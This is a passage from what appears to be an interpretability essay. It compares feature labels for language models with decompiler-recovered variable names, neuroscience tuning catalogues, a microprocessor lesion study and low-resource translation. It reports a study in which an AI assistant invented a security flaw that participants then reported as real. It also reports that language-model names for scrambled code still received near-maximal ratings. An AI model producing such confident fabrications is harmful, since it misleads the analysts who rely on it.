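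Good names helped a great deal. All six people who started with single-letter names in the list-reversing function could explain it only after seeing the names of its inputs, although they had every statement from the start. They also overlooked a "−1", which means that the last position in the range is left out, until they saw an input called endIndexExclusive. The exact times mean little because there were so few developers, all men from one company, but the misleading names are a useful warning.

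In both experiments, people had to say what a function was for. Names seem to matter less when people have to work out what a function returns for a given input. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had 50 computer science students predict the exact outputs of short functions. With the original code, 40.5% of the predictions were right. Meaningless names lowered this by 1.8 percentage points, misleading names by 2.4, and rearranging the order in which statements run by 6.3.

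Names had a small effect on average, but their effects in two programming languages were opposite. Meaningless names cut accuracy from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but raised it from 38% to 53% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Python readers had been guessing from the meaningful names instead of tracing the code. Chance may explain part of the contrast, since each percentage comes from about 60 attempts and could easily be off by twelve points. The study is therefore only weak evidence that names help readers understand the purpose of code more than its behavior. The idea does fit the library's function for late fees, whose variable names made its purpose obvious but not the exact charge.

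### How programs guess a name

Decompilers can use rules to fill in some names. Abusabha and Hwang describe tools that recognize loop counters, or that name a variable after its role in a call to a known library function. Such rules fail outside the patterns someone wrote down, so most recent tools learn from examples. Researchers record the variable names in open-source programs, compile and then decompile the programs, and train a network to predict each original name from the surrounding code. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) counts 30 name-recovery studies that train a model this way and 11 that use classical methods.

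One of the best-known tools, DIRE, recovered the programmer's exact name for 74.3% of variables in its original test. But many programs include the same library functions, so some functions in the test had also been in the training data. DIRE recovered 85.5% of the names in those functions and only 35.3% in functions it had never seen. Chen and colleagues reported 66.4% for their tool, DIRTY, but Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) point out in *Len or index or count, anything but v1* that this likewise falls to 36.9% on new functions, where analysts most need help.

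Pal and colleagues built their own tool, VarBERT, and trained it first on 5.2 million functions of human-written source code, then on decompiled code. It recovered 50.7% of names in new functions, against 38.0% for DIRTY. They also noticed that DIRTY's score counted placeholders as correct, such as when it predicted v2 where the decompiler had put v2. Without these matches, its score was 18.6%. However, exact matching is a strict test, since "count" would help a reader as much as "counter".

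Current language models write names that look much better, but it is unclear how much those names depend on the code. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, had Claude Sonnet 5 add names, types and comments to decompiled functions. A second model rated the raw output 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and the improved version 4.89. Asjad then replaced each occurrence of a variable with a random variable from the same function, which made it impossible to follow a value from one line to the next. The names the model gave this scrambled code were as close to the programmer's as before, and the readability ratings stayed near the maximum.

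The model's names were closer to the originals than chance would explain, even for 20 functions that Asjad had written for the test and kept unpublished. The model may have inferred the names from the arithmetic, loops and comparisons, which remain in place when the variables are scrambled. The test is small and could have missed a modest effect. Still, a reader who saw only the polished result could not have told that the code underneath no longer made sense.

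### Readers with machine-made names

The best test of whether such names help people is *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* by Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), a team that includes DIRTY's developers. They recruited 40 people with reverse engineering experience, 30 of them students. Each participant answered two questions about each of four decompiled functions, none longer than 50 lines. For each function, participants saw either the decompiler's plain output or the same code with DIRTY's names and types, chosen at random. Most questions were about behavior, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line or what the function could return.

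DIRTY's names and types made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. After adjusting for differences among people and questions, the odds of a right answer were about 7% lower with them, but the plausible range is from roughly 40% lower to 45% higher, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a similarly large harm. People with the annotated code took 26 seconds longer on average, which could also be due to chance. Schwartz (2025), a member of the team, calls the result surprising in a short summary, *"A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations" Published at DSN 2025*.

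One question shows how names can do damage. The function visits every item in a tree of data and calls another function on each. It has three inputs: the tree, the function to call, and some extra information to pass along. With DIRTY's names, the important lines looked roughly like this:

```c
postorder(t, e, cmp)
{
    /* ... */
    ret = e(cmp, t);
}
```

DIRTY correctly inferred that one input was a tree and another a function, but it attached the function's name and type to the wrong input. It named that input cmp, short for "compare", which suggests a function, but the code calls e and only passes cmp along as data. Almost everyone who saw the plain output matched the inputs to their roles correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names got them wrong. People who answered correctly explained that they had looked at how the code used each variable, while those who answered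 incorrectly had relied on the names, which one of them praised as very descriptive.

Participants strongly preferred DIRTY's names to the decompiler's placeholders, though not its types. Their opinions were a poor guide to what had helped them. On one function, people did better with DIRTY's annotations but often complained that the types had hindered them. Across the study, people who answered wrongly tended to trust the suggested types more.

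Developers evaluate these tools by measuring how similar the recovered names are to the originals. Yang and colleagues also checked these measures, and had twelve expert programmers rate the similarity as well. Participants gave slightly fewer correct answers and took longer when the experts rated the variable names as more similar. This doesn't establish that accurate names are harmful, because the study used only four functions, and DIRTY may happen to have done well on the harder ones. But the results don't support the assumption that a higher similarity score means better understanding.

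Pal and colleagues got a more encouraging result with VarBERT. They gave 27 students 13 decompiled functions, with or without VarBERT's names, and asked them to choose the right description of each function from four. The students were right 66.7% of the time with the names and 55.5% without, and were slightly faster with them. The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues tested whatever names a tool supplied, including wrong ones, while Pal and colleagues used only functions in which VarBERT had recovered at least 75% of the names correctly. Pal and colleagues also asked about purpose, where names can help most.

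### An assistant that does more than name

A language model can do more for a reverse engineer than rename variables. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for a total of 109 hours as they studied two programs, each with 26 functions and over 400 lines. Both programs protected a secret, and participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could get it. They had a language model's help with only one of the programs. The researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the grade by the minutes spent.

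By this measure, novices improved by 98%, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, which brought them level with the experts, who hardly improved. The 98% describes how fast novices came to understand the programs, so it doesn't mean they understood twice as much. The figure is also uncertain, because Basque and colleagues elsewhere give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. Participants used models such as GPT-4o, and experts might benefit more from today's models, which are far better.

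Of 1,517 requests to the assistant, 625 were for a summary of a function, 328 for a new function name and 287 for new variable names. People also asked it to recognize standard algorithms, explain library functions, look for security flaws and answer free-form questions. A summary describes what a function's statements do together, so for the library's function it could mention the ten-dollar maximum.

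The names, comments and types that people added themselves correlated with better understanding, but those the assistant added did not. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a hypothesis about what the code does, and that accepting a ready-made name skips this step. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already understand a function find it easier to name. People often read the assistant's summary of a function and then renamed the function by hand, and this sequence did correlate with faster understanding.

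The assistant was most useful for code that resembles something well documented. It correctly named functions that implement standard algorithms 85% of the time, against 66% for people, but it was no better than people on other functions. Experts with the assistant spent much less time on four standard algorithms and much more on two functions that the researchers had designed. When the assistant invented a security flaw, the three participants affected spent a long time on the functions concerned and then reported the flaw as real.

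### From variable names to feature labels

Feature labels are more like DIRTY's names than like a programmer's, because a machine usually infers them from context. So readers are likely to have the same problems with feature labels that they had with recovered names.

One way a label can be wrong is that it describes when a feature is active, while readers take it to describe what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features whose labels came from the passages that activate them most. Some were labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for passages in which a model mentions that it is an AI. Researchers usually confirm such a label by steering, which means strengthening or weakening the feature by hand, but they often try only one feature at one typical strength. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the steering more widely,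 they found effects that the label didn't describe. One small model switched to a contemplative tone, and another began to speak as "we".

They also found three features that could stand in for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's answers to unrelated tasks intact, while suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. This resembles the OR network, in which either input is enough to keep the output on. Accurate labels for all three features would not have revealed this redundancy, because the program's statements, not its names, determine how the features combine.

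Even a label that isn't wrong may be pleasant to read without being informative. Yang's participants liked names that did not measurably help them, and Asjad's judge gave high marks to names for scrambled code. Language models write feature labels just as fluently. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, the label "Actions performed by a subject or object" sounds like a finding but did worse than no label.

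In that case the score showed the problem with the label. But a label can also score well on a measure that barely tests understanding. The usual score covers only what activates a feature, so the label "doctor asking about a dose" would get a perfect score in both the AND and the OR network on the text anyone had seen. Scores based on steering would cover more of what matters, if researchers vary the steering enough to find effects like those Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found.

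Some of the evidence from software doesn't apply to language models. Nearly all these experiments used functions short enough to fit on a screen, with every statement present and legible. A reader who distrusted DIRTY's names could check the line where the code called e, but a researcher who distrusts a feature label usually has to run an experiment or trace the weights. Wrong labels are therefore likely to do more harm in research on language models than they did in Yang's study. The assistant's ability to recognize standard algorithms may not help much, since nobody has documented most of the algorithms that training produces.

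In another respect, the experiments probably understate the value of labels. A reader given one short function doesn't have to search for it, but a researcher with a dictionary of 100,000 features has to choose a few to study, which is hardly possible without labels. Basque and colleagues' programs, with 26 functions each, come closest to this situation. Of the ten participants who understood the program fastest with the assistant's help, nine asked it all their questions about most functions on their first visit to each function, and then continued on their own.

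## Catalogues of what neurons respond to

For more than sixty years, neuroscientists have recorded what individual brain cells respond to, much as researchers label a language model's features by the text that activates them. Skeptics argue that these records haven't explained how brains compute, so a long dictionary of features may also leave most of the work of understanding language models undone.

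Whether this follows depends on what the obstacle was. It may have been gaps in the catalogue, which matter much less for language models, or it may have been the difficulty of getting from even a complete catalogue to a mechanism.

### What a tuning curve leaves open

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher shows an animal stimuli that differ in one respect and counts the spikes that follow each. Suppose a neuron fires 2 times a second when the animal sees a horizontal bar, 12 times when the bar is tilted 45 degrees and 40 times when it is vertical. A graph of these rates against the angle is the neuron's tuning curve.

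Many neurons have curves like this in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They don't all produce them in the same way. A simple cell has one filter, which counts light positively in some stripes of a small patch of the image and negatively in the stripes between them. A light bar that excites the cell will silence it if the bar turns dark. A complex cell responds to light and dark bars alike. Carandini and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, describe the standard explanation, the energy model, in which the cell combines two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the filters' outputs are a and b, the response is

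R = a² + b²

When a striped pattern slides across the patch, a and b vary as the cosine and sine of its position. They might be 1 and 0 at one position and 0.87 and 0.5 a little further along, but their squares add up to about 1 both times. Swapping light and dark reverses the signs of a and b, which does not change their squares. The cell's response therefore depends on the angle of the stripes but not on their exact position. A researcher who varied only the angle could record the same tuning curve for a simple cell and a complex one.

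Support for the energy model came from different experiments. Researchers showed cats tens of thousands of complex patterns, analyzed the ones that came just before a spike, and found two filters of the expected kind in most complex cells. Carandini and colleagues call this agreement "not entirely surprising", because the analysis is particularly suited to finding squared terms. In monkeys, the same analysis found additional filters for some cells, some of which reduce the response.

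Tuning can also mislead people about where the brain keeps its information. Hu and colleagues recount how neuroscientists first proposed that the brain represents things with cells tuned to particular objects or faces, then turned to patterns across many cells, and later to how those patterns change over time. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about an animal's task from the remaining neurons after leaving out those that were selective on their own. In human vision, activity in much of the visual system reveals an object's category, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. So a list of tuned neurons can leave out cells that carry information and include others that have little to do with behavior.

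### Gaps in the catalogue

In a well-known estimate, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggest that as much as 85% of what V1 does is still unaccounted for. They multiplied two rough figures. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen puts the share of V1 neurons that researchers have adequately sampled at 40%, and calls this generous. Models typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the sampled neurons' responses to natural scenes. The product is the share accounted for, 12 to 16%.

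The sampling figure is low because researchers who lower an electrode into the cortex mostly find the cells that are easy to detect. Olshausen estimates that this method misses 5 to 10% of neurons because their signals are small, another 5 to 10% because they don't respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60% because they seldom fire. Researchers also can't test every possible stimulus. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of gray allows 2³⁸⁴ images, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

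The estimate is about twenty years old, and the multiplication is crude. It treats every unsampled neuron as wholly unexplained, and it counts a response as accounted for once a model predicts it, even if nobody knows what the response is for. Still, later surveys confirmed that the old catalogue was selective. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* explains that much of the early work used stimuli researchers had adjusted by hand to suit each neuron. The Observatory instead showed mice one standard set of stimuli while recording from about 60,000 neurons in their visual cortex. According to Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*, fewer than 10% behaved as the textbook model predicts. Roughly 60% responded reliably but in more specialized ways, and the remaining 30% didn't respond reliably to anything in the experiment.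 Saskia de Vries of the Allen Institute, who led the study, said the earlier work was not "a big mistake" but had described a very small fraction of the cells.

Researchers still select neurons this way. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 and analyzed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeats of the same image.

Neuroscientists are getting around some of these limits with "digital twins", artificial networks trained to predict each recorded neuron's response. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025) describes a twin that was trained on natural videos and also made accurate predictions for noise patterns and still images. With a twin, researchers can test a neuron on more than a million images, as in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*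 (2026). Showing a real mouse a million images at 7.5 a second, the rate in the minimodel study, would take 37 hours. But the 2026 study again excluded neurons that the twin predicts poorly, and its results are mostly about predicted responses. A twin is also a trained network whose weights nobody has explained, so a neuroscientist with a perfect one would have much the same problem as a researcher studying a language model.

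These gaps weaken the first step of the skeptical argument. Neuroscientists lacked many of the units, so their field isn't a clear case of having all the units without understanding how the system works. A fairer test would use a system in which researchers can record everything and somebody already knows how it works.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The idea for such a test began as a joke about radios. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) retells an essay in which the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, while the biologist would remove a transistor from each of a hundred radios and perhaps report that losing a certain transistor causes a statistically significant buzz.

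In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a more demanding version. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, in an Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out the connections among 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The reconstruction could run games in simulation, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire.

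Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead them toward this account.

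They began by damaging the chip, much as neuroscientists study brains by lesioning them. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently. Forcing transistors off instead could well have produced a different list, just as switching inputs on rather than off changed which ones seemed to matter in the AND and OR networks.

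They then measured tuning by counting each switch from off to on as a spike and comparing each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel just displayed. A small number were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows tuning curves for five of these, none of which is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect differences between stages of the game. If the screen is darker in a stage that also requires more arithmetic, for instance, parts of the adder will appear tuned to dark pixels. Labelling a transistor there "active when the pixel is dark" would be accurate and would predict its activity during that game, but it would not help explain the chip. They add that a neuron can show the same tuning whether it performs a calculation, supplies the inputs or receives the result.

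Several other methods produced results that resembled findings about brains:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Averaging activity over each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator (which holds results), with no influence in return during *Pitfall* | The accumulator also influences the registers |

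The last experiment comes closest to a dictionary of features. Jonas and Kording recorded all the transistors at once and used a method called non-negative matrix factorization, which rewrites the activity at each moment as a sum of a few patterns:

activity ≈ w₁**p**₁ + w₂**p**₂ + … + w₆**p**₆

Each pattern **p** is a list with one number per transistor, and each strength w changes over time. A sparse autoencoder also rewrites activations as a sum of patterns, but it has many more patterns and uses only a few at a time. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns' strengths with 25 signals they knew the chip uses. Some strengths followed the clock, which times every step, and one followed the signal for whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

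Both signals are real, and the processor can't run without them, but finding them explains very little about how the chip adds two numbers or selects the next instruction. Jonas and Kording knew which 25 signals to look for. People who examine a language model have no such list, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this makes it hard to tell whether a method has succeeded.

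### Whether full access is enough

Researchers often respond to comparisons with neuroscience by pointing out that artificial networks are far easier to examine. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls them closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and expects them to be much easier to understand than biological ones. Researchers can read every activation and weight in a model, run the same input as often as they like, and alter any part.

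The simulated processor offered all of this access, but access alone was not enough to understand it. The processor even fits Potts's description better than a language model does, because engineers designed every part of the chip, while nobody chose a language model's weights. Potts claims only that access should make the work easier and accepts that current methods may not succeed, so this result doesn't refute that claim. But researchers who study language models can't dismiss neuroscience's slow progress just because they have the weights.

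However, Jonas and Kording made little use of the access they had. They describe their work as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods. They ran only three games, and only during startup. They didn't control which instructions the processor was carrying out, so every recording mixed many operations. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience accused the two of attacking a straw man. Others told Jonas that they had thought of the same experiment years before. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who largely agreed with the criticism, said that "we don't actually understand how the brain computes".

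NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* outlines a better way to use the access. The experimenter sets the voltages on a single transistor and measures what comes out, which soon shows that it is a switch. The experimenter then tests small groups of transistors. If a group has two inputs, trying all four combinations shows whether it computes AND, XOR or something else. An XOR and an AND that share two inputs can add two binary digits, with the XOR giving the sum and the AND giving the carry. An experimenter could therefore work up from switches to adders, and from adders to the arithmetic unit. Watching *Donkey Kong* start up might never show all four combinations, just as ordinary text did not in the example about doctors.

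The procedure only works if the experimenter knows which transistors belong together. Jonas and Kording say that it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, since they could then have looked for one. The Visual6502 group had reconstructed the chip from photographs without measuring any tuning, and engineers can recognize an adder in the result because they have built adders. So the chip can be understood, and the neuroscience methods were at fault for not explaining it, as Jonas and Kording also conclude. Researchers who study language models already have the model's wiring, whereas Visual6502 had to recover the chip's, but they lack the kind of knowledge engineers have about what such wiring usually does.

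The study is also a worse guide to language models because a processor's software is separate from its hardware, so *Donkey Kong* is not in the chip. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski raised this problem with respect to brains. In Olah's comparison with software, a network's architecture corresponds to the processor and its weights to the program. Disabling a feature is therefore more like deleting a line of *Donkey Kong*'s code than like damaging a transistor. Many lines of code are specific to *Donkey Kong*, though no transistor is, so it is not absurd for a feature to serve one task.

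### Damage and recovery in living brains

Sejnowski's other objection was that brains have backup circuits, while damage to a processor often stops it completely. This difference is real, but it makes experiments on brains harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted the bird's song at once. When experimenters destroyed the region, the song suffered but then recovered. Someone who had seen only the silencing would think that the bird needs the region to sing. The sudden loss of input from the region probably disrupted circuits further along, which could work without that input once they had adjusted.

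Interventions on language models resemble the silencing. When researchers switch a feature off in the middle of a computation, the later layers receive activations that may never have occurred in training. The weights can't adjust afterwards the way the bird's brain did, though later components may compensate for part of the damage. The size of the effect can therefore overstate or understate the feature's importance.

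Such interventions are more informative when they are chosen to distinguish between explanations, as in the earlier experiment on mice, where researchers silenced one or both halves of a motor area. The neurons' tuning was compatible with three explanations: each half might sustain its own activity before a movement, the two might hold redundant copies, or they might depend on each other. These explanations implied different patterns of recovery, so the researchers compared silencing one half with silencing both. The results supported a mixture in which each half can sustain the activity alone but also helps the other recover.

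Even very precise damage can be hard to interpret when researchers have no rival explanations to test. NeuWrite West describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on zebrafish larvae, which swim to hold their position when stripes moving beneath them give the impression of a current. The researchers recorded nearly every neuron in the brain, picked out small groups with similar tuning, and destroyed them with a laser. Destroying groups tuned to swimming had widely varying effects. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but destroying one area that researchers had thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

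### A circuit that somebody explained

One of neuroscience's clearest successes is its work on the circuit a fruit fly uses to track which way it is facing. When researchers hold a fly in place and let it walk in virtual reality, a "bump" of activity travels around a ring of neurons in its brain as it turns. The bump remains when the visual cue disappears and keeps moving as the fly walks in the dark. So each neuron in the ring is tuned to a heading, but a full set of tuning curves wouldn't explain what holds the bump together or what moves it.

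Theorists had proposed a model called a ring attractor to explain similar cells in rats. If neurons excite their neighbors and inhibit the cells across the ring, the most active group suppresses the others and a single bump of activity remains. Such a model can reproduce the fly's activity, but this doesn't show that the fly's brain has the same wiring. In *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits*, Pisokas (2021) therefore worked from the anatomy, sorting the neurons into four types, numbering the compartments where they meet, drawing an arrow for each connection, and merging neurons that had the same inputs and outputs. This reduced the circuit to a ring with eight positions.

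The ring lies in one part of the brain, and the neurons also connect through a second part, the bridge. Suppose the bump is at position 2 of the ring.

- E-PG neurons carry the activity from position 2 of the ring to compartment 2 on both sides of the bridge.
- P-EG neurons send it back to position 2, which keeps the bump going.
- P-EN neurons send it back one step to either side, to positions 1 and 3.
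- Delta7 neurons inhibit one another all the way around, so that only one bump survives.

While the fly walks straight, positions 1 and 3 receive equal activity and the bump stays where it is. When the fly turns, the P-EN neurons on one side of the bridge can receive extra input that reflects the speed of the turn. If those neurons project to position 3, it receives more activity than position 1, and the bump moves there. This account lets us make predictions that we could not make from any tuning curve. For example, if the P-EN neurons on one side stopped working, the bump should have trouble moving in one direction but not in the other.

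The recordings indicated one bump in the ring and one on each side of the bridge, and Pisokas used this to decide which neurons to merge. Some of the account also rests on assumptions. Pisokas inferred connections from overlapping branches and assumed which neuron types excite and which inhibit, although genetic evidence agrees with those assumptions.

Wiring diagrams alone don't usually explain this much. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that mapping all the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behavior. In the fly, researchers also had a clear idea of what the circuit was for and a theory of how a circuit could do it. He and colleagues recommend starting by asking what a circuit is for and how it could do that. They borrow an example from the vision scientist David Marr, who advised anyone studying how birds fly to begin with aerodynamics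 instead of what feathers are made of.

### Where the comparison misjudges the work

The comparison with neuroscience makes the remaining work on language models look larger than it is in several ways. Neuroscientists have spent much of their effort just obtaining the catalogue, because the cells were noisy and researchers could reach only a few at a time. A language model's developers can record every activation. They also know which connections excite and which inhibit, which Pisokas had to assume.

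The most important difference is that researchers can test a feature by measuring its effect on the output. A tuning curve relates a stimulus to a neuron's response but doesn't show what the response does. Neuroscientists can investigate that by stimulating or silencing cells, but this is laborious, and the animal is never in quite the same state twice. In a language model, a researcher can alter a feature, hold everything else about the input fixed, and measure the change in the probability of every possible next token, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their apostrophe feature. A dictionary that includes such tests contains more information than a catalogue of tuning, and the tests would probably have ruled out the five transistors that seemed to be tuned to brightness. But they still measure effects, and the finches and the zebrafish show that a component's effect can differ greatly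 from its role.

In other ways, the comparison understates the difficulty of the work. Neuroscientists know that their units are physical cells, whereas people still disagree about whether features or neurons are the right units in a language model. The fly's circuit has four types of neuron in a pattern that repeats around a ring, and most of Pisokas's simplification came from that regularity. A language model's architecture repeats too, but its weights have no comparable visible layout. None of the methods that Jonas and Kording tried explained the processor, even though it had only 3,510 switches.

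The researchers studying the fly also knew what they were trying to explain, because a walking animal has an obvious use for a compass. He et al. observe that interpretability research has mostly looked for the parts that carry out a behavior and has paid much less attention to the problem the behavior solves. Before anyone searches for a deception circuit, they would want to know what counts as success for the model, and what about its input and internal state determines whether it lies. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers have more freedom in choosing a language model's input, but even a short sentence involves grammar, facts and style at once, and nobody knows how to give the model text that exercises only one of them.

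## Knowing a language's words without its grammar

The comparison with a foreign language treats a model's features as words whose grammar researchers have yet to learn. Anthropic used a version of it in 2024 in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, a public account of the features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to the account, features are combinations of neurons and the model's internal states are combinations of features, just as English words are combinations of letters and sentences are combinations of words.

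Anthropic had extracted millions of features from the model's middle layer, for things as different as San Francisco, immunology and bugs in computer code. These were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and finding the rest with the same technique would have taken far more computation than training the model did. According to the account, knowing a model's representations also doesn't show how the model uses them, so researchers "still need to find the circuits". Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* makes a related comparison to an alphabet, whose characters take on meaning only alongside other characters, and adds that "we don't know how that alphabet fits together".

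*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes linking some features into circuits. It also reports signs of a "language of thought", because the model's processing of simple sentences overlapped when researchers translated them into several languages. The overlap is evidence of shared concepts, but not of how the model combines them.

Anthropic used the comparison with words and sentences mainly to explain what a feature is. Using it to judge the remaining work requires knowing how much a reader can understand from words alone, and whether a network's features resemble words in the ways that matter.

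### What grammar adds

A language's lexicon is its stock of words and their meanings. Its grammar is the set of rules for combining words, including their order and endings. Meaning is compositional if the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. "Only Ana paid Ben" and "Ana paid only Ben" contain the same four words, but the first means nobody else paid Ben, and the second means Ana paid nobody else.

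Readers who know a language's words but not its grammar can often guess what a sentence means. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sentence in Kalamang, a recently documented language with almost no presence on the web. The sentence includes the words *bal* (dog), *sor* (fish) and *na* (consume), and an ending on *sor* marks the fish as the thing consumed. Someone who ignored the ending would probably still guess correctly, since dogs eat fish more often than fish eat dogs. The guess would be riskier if the words meant "dog", "man" and "bite".

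Word order affects a sentence's meaning, but a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an internal state by adding features together, and a sum is the same in any order. If the only features were "dog", "man" and "biting", the sum would be the same whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. Language models easily tell these cases apart, so they must represent the difference somehow, perhaps with separate features for a dog that bites and a dog that gets bitten, or by storing information at different positions in the text. A network's "grammar" would therefore include its conventions for representing who did what, as well as the rules by which its weights turn one state into the next. Anthropic's remark about circuits is mainly about those rules.

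### Translating Kalamang with and without a grammar

Tanzer and colleagues created a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a language model translates between English and Kalamang. The model can consult a 500-page grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Aycock and colleagues objected that the original experiments did not separate the book's explanations from its many translated examples. They split the two and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, different combinations of the materials.

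The scores below use chrF++, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short character strings, words and pairs of neighboring words. A perfect match scores 100.

| Help | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word-for-word substitution, without Gemini | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations, without its examples | 22.6 | 27.5 |
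| A small selection of the book's example sentences | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| All the example sentences | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| All the example sentences and the word list | 34.7 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book and the word list | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The word list alone more than doubled the model's scores, and did better than the explanations, which are nine times as long. Gemini with a word list also scored about ten points higher than word-for-word substitution. Most of that gain presumably came from what Gemini had already learned about the world and other languages, since a word list contains little grammar. It may contain some, because *Cartridges* (2025) notes that the list in the original test gives each word's part of speech.

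Adding the explanations to the examples made almost no difference for Kalamang. Translations into Kalamang scored 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the examples in their most useful format, and translations into English scored 0.3 points lower. For Nepali and Guarani, translations scored up to 4 points higher with the examples than with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the models could use grammatical explanations effectively for translation, and they recommend collecting translated sentences instead.

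This doesn't mean grammar is unimportant. The examples contain grammar in use, and the most useful format also labeled the grammatical role of each part of a word. The score also gives little weight to grammar. If the right translation is "the dog bit the man" and a model writes "the man bit the dog", all five words match, as do three of the four pairs of neighboring words. And the test had only 100 short, easy sentences.

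Grammar mattered more when the task required it. Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to tell real Kalamang sentences from copies with some words swapped. Gemini was up to 8% more accurate when the prompt listed general traits of Kalamang and English, such as their rules for word order, than when it contained the whole book. So the model could use grammatical information in a suitable form, at least for this task.

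Aycock and colleagues also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences. Its translations into Kalamang scored within 0.2 points of those by Gemini, which had the whole book, even though the small model was given no grammar rules. Whatever it learned about Kalamang grammar was stored in its weights, in a form nobody could read.

### Languages and networks compared

Someone reading Kalamang with only a word list already knows a lot that helps. People everywhere talk about eating, owning and giving, and anyone who can use a word list already speaks another language with nouns, verbs and ways to mark who did what. Researchers have no such background for a network's internal states. They can guess what a model does with "dose question" and "doctor", but they base the guess on how people behave, not on other networks whose rules somebody has worked out. Researchers who judge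 their progress by how much a human reader can understand from a word list will therefore underestimate the remaining work.

Human grammars are also compact. Linguists have recorded nearly 100 general traits for Kalamang, and its grammar book is about 100,000 tokens long. A rule about endings applies to thousands of nouns, including ones a reader has never seen. A network may have general rules too, but training does not require them to be few or easy to state. In the worst case, a network could have nearly as many rules as weights.

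Speakers of a language must share most of their words to understand one another, and a linguist who compiles a word list records something that already exists. A dictionary of features, however, depends partly on the researcher's method, and even on the random values its training starts from.

A grammar helps a reader work out what a sentence means, but it doesn't explain why the writer chose that sentence or what the writer would have said in other circumstances. People most want to know these things about a language model, so much of the work would remain even with a complete grammar, in the linguist's sense, of the model's internal states.

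Researchers who study language models, however, can get far more data than linguists can. Translated sentences helped most in translating Kalamang, but only a few thousand exist. Researchers can collect as many pairs of texts and activations as they like, and use them to train a translator without first writing a grammar.

### Activation oracles

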